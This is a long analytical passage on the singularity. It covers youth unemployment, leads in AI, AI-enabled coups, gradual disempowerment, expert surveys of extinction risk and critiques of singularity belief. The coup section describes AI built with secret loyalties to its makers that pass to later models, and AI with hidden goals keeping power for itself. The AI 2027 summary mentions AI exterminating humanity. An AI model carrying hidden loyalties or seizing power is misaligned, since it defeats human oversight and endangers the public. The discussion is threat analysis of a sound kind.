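Rising unemployment among recent graduates is weaker evidence that AI is displacing workers than it first appears. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* points out that graduates' job prospects were already worsening before firms widely adopted AI. In September 2023 only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler cite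 an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work can account for 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019. If so, AI could explain only a minority of the rise.

Studies of firms that use AI heavily have reached opposite results on entry-level jobs. Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning found that entry-level staff make up 19 per cent of the workforce at start-ups built around AI and 30 per cent at other start-ups, according to Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge*. After they adjusted for industry and the age of the firm, the gap fell to about four percentage points. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which the biggest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent within two years. But firms that are already growing can better afford AI, so the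 spending may not have caused the hiring.

In South Korea, 285,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 had jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that 94 per cent of these losses were in industries highly exposed to AI, while employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The country's shrinking young population must explain part of the fall, but it doesn't explain why older workers gained jobs in those industries.

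None of this is yet the unemployment Vinge described. In America, young people's employment has grown in jobs less exposed to AI, and workers displaced by earlier waves of automation found work by moving to other jobs. That may not be possible this time if AI can also do the jobs they would move to.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Vinge took the phrase "rather sinister elite" from an informal reviewer of his essay, who applied it to people with enhanced minds. Such people would be better than others at obtaining the next enhancement, so their advantage could grow as in Good's loop. Vinge added that they would still have instincts, evolved over millions of years, that make people see competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

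Nobody has come close to enhancing a human mind to this degree, and the worry has shifted to the people who own or command AI, who need not be cleverer than anyone else. Srugim, an Israeli news site, reports that Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors warn that a state or company could use a lead in AI to gain exceptional economic, military and technological power.

The faster AI progresses, the more a lead of a few months is worth. If capability doubles every four months, a rival four months behind has AI half as capable as the leader's. If both progress ten times as fast, the rival's AI has less than a thousandth of the leader's capability. The leader could use this advantage to break into the rival's computers, design better weapons or buy up the chips the rival needs.

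However, the advantage lasts only as long as the leader's AI keeps improving. If it levels off, the rival catches up four months later. The leader would have to make its advantage permanent before then, and much of what that requires is physical, such as factories and armies. Even a thousandfold advantage in software does not protect a country from nuclear retaliation. A small lead could therefore become decisive only if the intelligence explosion lasts long enough or the leader can sabotage its rivals.

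Competition between the owners of AI is the usual safeguard against such a concentration of power. If several companies sell similar systems, none can dictate terms, and falling prices pass much of the benefit on to customers. But competition also makes it harder for any company to slow down. It protects workers less, since they would still have to compete with cheap machines whoever owned them, and it fails if one company gets far enough ahead.

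### Seizing power with AI

Even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can lose documents or leak them, and workers can strike. A coup usually succeeds only if enough of these people cooperate or stay out of the way. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because a few people could replace those whose cooperation they now need. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

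- A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey that person alone.
- People who build AI could give it a secret loyalty to themselves. The loyalty could pass to later models that the AI helps to build, and from there into the army and government.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is better than anybody else at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

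Secret loyalty is especially worrying because a system's buyers might not be able to detect it. If a government bought all its military AI from one company, that company's staff could gain more power over the army than the government had.

The argument requires machines that obey, so it is almost the reverse of the fear that machines will pursue their own goals. But the two dangers are connected. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people attempting such a coup have to trust their AI, because they cannot easily use other people to control it. If the AI has hidden goals, it could keep the power for itself.

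A coup of this kind would need AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, but it would not need an intelligence explosion. Installing such AI throughout an army would take years and leave a record in contracts and budgets, which gives legislators a chance to intervene. They could require that military AI refuse illegal orders, that independent experts check it for hidden loyalties and that no single person control it. These measures would be much easier to adopt before AI replaces human soldiers and officials.

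### War over superior machines

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thinks that people may fight a world war over whether to build superior machines. He had raised the issue by May 1989, when he wrote the essay *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine vastly more intelligent than humans. His later paper *The Artilect War* divides humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, "Terrans", who oppose them, and "Cyborgs", who want to become artilects themselves.

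De Garis thinks Cosmists would see building artilects as a kind of religion and the next step in evolution. Industry and defence ministries would support them, since neither China nor the United States could risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers. Terrans would fear that artilects might exterminate humanity as pests, and would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives. They would know that they had to act before the artilects became too powerful to defeat, so they would plan to strike first. The Cosmists could follow the same reasoning and would prepare for the attack.

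De Garis's logic is coherent, but his evidence that billions would die is poor. He extrapolates from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). Three wars are too few to establish a law, and no war since 1945 has come close to the death toll his curve implies. He also notes that audiences at his talks split roughly evenly when he asks whether humanity should build artilects. But raising a hand against a technology is very different from being willing to kill over it, and in 2026 American opponents of the technology were introducing bills.

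Two governments could go to war over AI for a simpler reason. If one expects its rival to gain a decisive lead soon, it may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. The rival could promise not to abuse its lead, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was ahead. Data centres and chip factories are large, fixed targets, and countries have attacked dangerous technology before, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

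Suppose a government believes domination by a rival would be five times as bad as the war it would start by attacking. If an attack is certain to stop the rival, the government has a reason to attack once it thinks the chance of domination is above one in five. If the attack has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to two in five. Nuclear retaliation would make the war far worse and so raise the threshold much further.

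A government might attack because it believes a rival is close to a decisive lead, even if that belief is wrong. War could therefore break out over a singularity that was never going to happen, and exaggerated claims about AI progress make this more likely. Inspections would help by reassuring a government that its rival was further behind than it feared, or by verifying an agreement to slow down.

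### Gradual disempowerment

When Vinge wrote about extinction, he mentioned Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, that governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". The idea has since become part of a broader theory. According to 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, the Industrial Revolution helped democracy flourish because nations needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive. AI that could do these citizens' work might reverse the trend.

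Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They hold that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a coup, a hostile machine or a sudden leap in technology. The process would run as follows:

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and creators.
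2. AI becomes a cheaper or better replacement for people in these roles. Any company or country that refuses to use it falls behind, so nearly all of them use it.
3. People earn less, and governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies. Strikes and refusals to cooperate lose their force, so institutions can ignore what people want at little cost.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on influencing laws, and AI systems that produce most of the news and entertainment can change what voters want.
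5. By the time people want to reverse the process, they no longer have the means to do it.

Even if every AI system obeyed the company that owned it, competition between companies could still produce an economy that does little for most people. Some countries with large oil revenues are a partial precedent, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens and often give them less say in government.

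Pensioners are a good counterexample to the third step. They do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote. So people can keep political influence after their labour stops being useful, at least while elections work. But elections work partly because officials count the votes honestly and soldiers accept the result. If AI took over those jobs, everyone would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled it. Automating government and the army is therefore probably the most dangerous part of the process, more so than automating offices and factories.

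Another weakness is the assumption that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted technological progress with the gradual loss of human power. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for important work, people would keep some leverage. The assumption is much less demanding than Good's, though, because progress would only have to continue, not accelerate.

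### Redistribution and slow adoption

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher form of the process, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic necessities. It suggests managing the spread of AI through society and making sure people's needs are met. Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, or give citizens shares in AI companies.

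If AI did produce explosive growth, this would be affordable. In an economy ten times as large as today's, a 10 per cent tax would raise as much as the whole economy now produces. A country without its own AI companies would probably find it harder to raise the money, since the profits would be abroad.

Redistribution would also leave people dependent on those who pay them. Vinge's most hopeful scenario included benign treatment for people who remained unenhanced, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Such people could be rich and still have no say in what happened to them. To have a say, they would also need rights that the people in control could not simply withdraw. The best chance of securing these rights is while governments and companies still need citizens.

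Slow adoption would give them more time. Companies have to reorganise their work before AI can replace many of their staff, and hospitals, courts and schools tend to change slowly. This is a good reason to expect unemployment to rise over years rather than months. Slow adoption offers less protection against a coup, since only one army or government would need to adopt AI, and none against a government that attacks because it expects the worst. A slow loss of influence may also be harder to resist than a fast one, because no single step seems worth fighting over.

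### Minds used as components

Vinge expected human-like minds to serve as components. Some might control machines or perform the lower functions of a larger intelligence. Others might be very human, but with a "one-sidedness, a *dedication*" that would put them in a mental hospital today. He suggested that these minds might be the closest thing to human beings left.

For anyone to suffer this harm, three things have to be true:

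- Digital minds can be conscious, or can have interests that matter morally for some other reason.
- Their lives as components are bad for them, or creating them for this purpose wrongs them in some other way.
- Their owners have a reason to use minds of this kind instead of programs that feel nothing.

Searle would reject the first condition, since he thinks a program could copy all our behaviour and still understand nothing. An exact emulation of a human brain is the hardest case for his view. If it said it was in pain, it would do so for the same functional reasons a person does. A language model's report of pain is much less clear evidence, because the model has learned from human writing how people describe pain.

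It is also uncertain whether such a life would be bad. A mind that loves processing signals and wants nothing else may not suffer. Many people would still think it wrong to create a person who could not want a better life. Vinge's phrase about the mental hospital suggests that he felt this too, though he did not argue for it.

The economic condition may be the weakest of the three. A program that does a single job has little obvious need for a human-like mind, and a conscious program might waste computing power on thoughts unrelated to the job. But engineers might copy the human mind because it already works, just as Vinge expected them to find uses for "human equivalent automation". They might also create consciousness by accident and have no way to test for it.

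If all three conditions were met, the harm could be enormous, because digital minds would be easy to copy. A company that ran a million copies of a suffering mind would cause a million times as much suffering as one that ran a single copy. The minds could be less intelligent than people, since animals can suffer and perhaps some simple programs could too.

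## Expert surveys and dated predictions

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how likely one is. Several groups have instead asked AI researchers for their estimates, and a few writers have predicted specific dates.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research project AI Impacts runs the largest of these surveys. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) presented Good's loop as an argument. According to this argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up technology in general and AI in particular, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

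Of the 299 researchers who rated this argument, 29 per cent thought it likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. The field therefore has no consensus on Good's loop. The question was also conditional on AI doing nearly all the research, so a researcher could accept the argument without expecting an intelligence explosion.

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the size of each survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of such machines:

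| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

In these surveys, the expected wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years to 18. It would have stayed about the same if the old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away were true of them.

AI Impacts published the latest figures in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024, when even the leading models had time horizons of less than an hour.

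The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to do every task, the date was 2042, but for every occupation it was 2098. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported an even larger gap in 2023, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts does not know why the dates differ so much. At least one of the two cannot be a considered forecast, and people can quote whichever suits them.

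Some of the precision comes from the analysis. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each researcher's points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. If a researcher gives a 10 per cent chance in twenty years and 30 per cent in fifty, the year in which the chance reaches 50 per cent depends on the curve the analysts choose.

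### The chance of extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. In December 2024 the median was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. One likely reason is that people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10 per cent, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become twice as worried.

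The two medians give little indication of how far researchers disagree. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred and someone who thinks it is one in three probably disagree about whether the basic argument is sound.

The result holds up across similar wordings. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the project used four versions of the question in 2023, including one limited to the next hundred years. Three had a median answer of 5 per cent and one had a median of 10 per cent. But all four covered extinction or something similarly bad, and most included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, mentioned only extinction.

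Other groups give very different estimates. In an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, a figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also quotes. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other forecasting questions, put it at about 0.4 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimates more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares our chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

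A researcher can take a one-in-ten chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about harm that is already happening. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites an open-ended study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their primary concern.

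GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts who judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to be catastrophic by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The experts counted more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses or comparable harm as a catastrophe. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The figures are therefore little evidence of how likely extinction is. They also should not be added together, because the risks overlap.

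### Who answers

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. For example, if only 30 per cent of those who did not reply would have put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32 per cent instead of 51.

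Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this problem in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This makes bias by characteristics such as seniority or country less likely, but the check could not cover the opinions of people who never answered. The bias could also go the other way. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

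Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the dangers of AI, who answered nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience's median estimate before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. Because these people had chosen to attend and answered more than two years later, the difference is weak evidence of how the public compares with experts.

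Small polls need even more caution. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 per cent said that it already exists and 35 per cent that it is between three and 25 years away. Even in a random sample of this size, the first figure could easily be off by eight points, and this sample was not random. Respondents may also have interpreted the term differently, some as AI that helps with research and others as AI that can do it without people.

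### Academics and company researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports in-depth interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. The team had invited 182 people. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

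Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

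Company researchers said that their leaders encourage them to discuss self-improvement, and that they had seen sceptical arguments repeatedly turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism. One said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The companies may be confident for less flattering reasons. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them, and the companies have investors to impress. But their staff also see models that outsiders cannot test, and 25 interviews cannot show whether this better information or the stronger motive to believe in fast progress matters more.

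Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, partly through a training programme in AI safety, so the figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the count. In 15 interviews, for example, researchers distinguished between running experiments and choosing which ones to run, and many expected the choice to be harder for AI. The evidence from 2026 so far supports that expectation.

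One company researcher suggested that the time horizon might have to double five more times to reach 40 hours, a milestone on the way to automated research. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached that level about a year later, but people still set OpenAI's research priorities, so the milestone seems to have come before the automation.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results from April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that was better than nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but mediocre at running a company would not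 qualify.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These dates are later than the 2042 given by AI Impacts' respondents, even though AI Impacts' definition also covers physical work and should be harder to meet. The panel consists of different people, who had to predict what other experts would agree on, and this may explain the gap. Whatever its cause, the gap is a reason not to treat either date as the view of "the experts".

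Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misreport. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) writes that the average expert sees a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

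The panel's experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up half of the 2040 sales of newly approved American drugs, while the quarter with the lowest forecasts expected a tenth.

### The dates of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Although a single failure does not refute a claim that something is probable, Good's prediction was far off. In 2000 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation, let alone design a better machine.

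Vinge knew that such predictions had a poor record. He cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, always about thirty years ahead. To avoid this, he gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed. Hardware improved as he had expected, making computing power far cheaper.

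Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The 2029 date is now at the late end of what the heads of leading AI companies predict, though it long seemed rash. Human-level AI in 2029 would not prove him right about 2045, because machines could match humans and then improve slowly.

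### AI 2027

The most detailed dated forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending, AI then exterminates humanity, while in the other, people slow AI development in time to keep control. *AI 2027* presents 2027 as a plausible year for these advances, though some of its authors thought a later year more likely.

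In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of their other predictions were on track. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence around spring 2029.

Few forecasters make predictions specific enough to grade, and fewer publish a result that counts against them. But the authors graded their own predictions, and 2025 was the easy part of the scenario, before AI was supposed to speed up its own development much. The scenario's prediction that AI would make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026 is a better test. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least that size in September, so the scenario is somewhat behind schedule, but not far enough behind to dismiss.

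### Predictions that AI progress overtook

Enthusiasts have predicted dates that were too early for sixty years, but in recent years sceptics and professional forecasters have often underestimated progress. In March 2022 Marcus published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Some of his complaints, such as the unreliability of language models, were justified and still are, but progress did not stop. AI models have since gone from completing tasks that take people seconds to completing tasks that take them many hours.

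In the tournament that produced the low extinction estimates, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 per cent. AI reached that standard in the summer of 2025. This weakens any argument that relies on their judgement about AI, though it does not show that their extinction estimates were too low.

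The institute's newer panel has fared little better. In the spring of 2026 its median expert expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and did not expect it to reach eight hours until about 2030. By October the benchmark estimates that Naam cites already implied roughly six to nine hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports that a quarter of the experts gave only a 30 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the proof that Alpöge found with Claude's help holds up, AI has at least helped to solve one 14 years before that date.

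These surprises all involve work that is easy to check, so they are much weaker evidence that AI will also be able to run a company or choose a good research question sooner than people expect.

### Expert opinion about an unprecedented event

Weather forecasters learn how accurate they are by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on predictions about intelligence explosions or human extinction. Experts who predict next year's benchmark scores well may have no special skill at predicting what a superintelligence would do, and many have predicted even the scores poorly.

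Surveying more people doesn't solve this problem. Averaging more answers helps most when their errors are largely independent, but AI researchers have read many of the same arguments and watched the same models improve. If those arguments contain a mistake, a larger survey will reproduce it.

Surveys are better evidence about the state of the debate. They show that AI researchers do not agree that an intelligence explosion is coming, and that more than a few eccentrics take the danger seriously. Governments do not need an exact probability to act on this. If the true chance of extinction were a tenth of the 2024 median, it would still be 1 per cent, and no regulator would license an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone on board.

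## Harms attributed to belief in the singularity

Acting on a small chance of extinction makes sense only if the precautions do less damage than they prevent. Some critics think belief in the singularity already does serious damage, whether or not the singularity ever comes. They say the belief works like a religion, continues the ideology of eugenics, diverts attention and money from present harms, and helps companies sell AI.

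### The comparison with religion

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, attacked a set of beliefs he called cybernetic totalism. Its followers hold that people are only patterns of information and that ever faster computers will soon master matter and life. Lanier compared these beliefs to a religion, pointing out that they include an end of the world, which followers then expected around 2020.

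Jaron Lanier doubted that the singularity would come because software was not improving the way hardware was. Programs became slower and more bloated as chips got faster, and they still crashed. But he worried more about how believing in the singularity affects people. He argued that if we treat a computer as intelligent, we may lower our own standards to make it look clever, and adapt ourselves to bad software instead of fixing it. He also compared the belief to political ideologies that claim to know where history must go.

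A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". In some Christian teaching, the Rapture is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven. The parallels with religion are clear. Kurzweil offers a date and a form of eternal life, Yudkowsky warns of doom, and a small group of engineers decides which outcome everyone gets. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on the public debate about such risks, quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* piece in which critics said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research".

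The evidence for this charge consists of similarities between texts. These may explain why the idea attracts people, but they are not evidence about whether machines will design better machines. Climate scientists also warn of disaster and ask for sacrifices. A better test is how believers treat failed predictions, and their record is mixed. Enthusiasts have moved their predicted dates for decades, but the *AI 2027* team graded its own forecast and published the unfavorable result.

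The most plausible harm is fatalism. Anyone who shares Vinge's view that nobody can stop the singularity has little reason to argue about who should build AI or on what terms. Nobody seems to have measured whether believers give up on politics. Many now campaign for new laws, which suggests that belief does not always make people passive.

### Roots in eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a historical charge in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share members, donors and a hope that technology will create a far better future, often with beings superior to humans. Singularitarians expect a singularity and want to help bring it about safely.

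Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to Julian Huxley, a biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Later transhumanists rejected state control of breeding and wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements. Gebru and Torres think these transhumanists kept the goal of a superior kind of human and the habit of ranking people by intelligence. They argue that both persist in the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that this race harms poor and marginalised people while its leaders promise a utopia for all.

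The history of the singularity partly supports Gebru and Torres. Good, for example, had the idea of breeding human geniuses. But their bundle includes both Kurzweil, who looks forward to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants to ban it. Gebru and Torres see this as a quarrel within one outlook. That fairly describes where the two men's ideas come from, but it is little help in deciding which of them is right.

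An idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson promoted eugenics while developing much of modern statistics, including the correlation coefficient, which is still valid. But origins can be a reason to check for inherited assumptions. One such assumption may be that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which Riemer and Peter reject on other grounds.

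Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers make a product safe by testing it against a stated purpose. A system that is supposed to do everything has no complete list of tests, so nobody can show that it is safe. They prefer narrower systems built for defined tasks. This is a good point, and people who fear a superintelligence could accept all of it.

### Attention and money

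In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça likewise argued in 2025 that the singularity draws attention away from present harms. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested this might happen because the wonderful stories in books by Tegmark and Bostrom make superintelligence very easy to talk about. The academic added that the easiest topic to talk about is not necessarily the one that poses the greatest risk.

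El Louadi tries to make the charge precise by sorting risks into two levels. Job losses, biased systems and concentrated power are "observable", while superintelligence with bad goals is "speculative". He argues that confusing the levels misdirects funding and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. The division is not entirely clean, because one of his observable harms, "300M+ jobs at risk", is a forecast about jobs that people still have.

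Thorstad has also criticised the idea's effect on philanthropy. Some donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar, have shifted their giving from global health towards preventing an AI catastrophe. He thinks the arguments for this shift are too weak.

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best health charities can save a life for around 5,000 dollars, so 100 million dollars would save about 20,000 people. The same money spent on AI safety would have to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 400,000 to save, on average, as many of the eight billion people now alive. Nobody can measure so small a change, and a donor could justify almost any project by assuming it. If Thorstad is right about growth, the true reduction could be far smaller.

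Spending on AI safety involves a real trade-off for a donor who would otherwise have paid for malaria nets, but it diverts little of society's money. A hundred million dollars spent on safety is 0.04 per cent of the $250 billion that El Louadi gives as projected spending on AI research in 2025. If belief in superintelligence has diverted money on a large scale, most of that money has gone into building AI.

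### Testing the distraction charge

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose one afterwards to fit the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

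Each experiment had four groups of participants. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

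The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeated in the third experiment |
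|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would appear to be supported by chance alone. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the threshold after correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

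*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the result, notes that Hoes had dismissed the long-term fears as "sci-fi doom". This makes the finding a little more credible, because she had no obvious wish to defend the people who hold those fears.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or jobs. They show much less about the effect on budgets and laws. Participants can rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, but a parliament that spends a week on superintelligence has a week less for everything else. Reading five headlines is also different from living through years of news coverage, which the control group had done like everyone else.

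*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assessed each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown while talk of extinction spread. But interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT appeared, so attention to present harms might have grown even more if talk of extinction had not competed with it. To find out, researchers would have to compare how legislatures and funders divided their time and money before and after 2023.

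### Commercial interests

Critics are suspicious of companies that sell AI while warning that it could destroy us. An essay in Flux on why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" argues, in part, that a company gives up far less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm its products do now. A warning can also advertise a product by implying that it is powerful enough to end the world. Altman's announcement that the singularity had arrived similarly makes OpenAI's products seem powerful.

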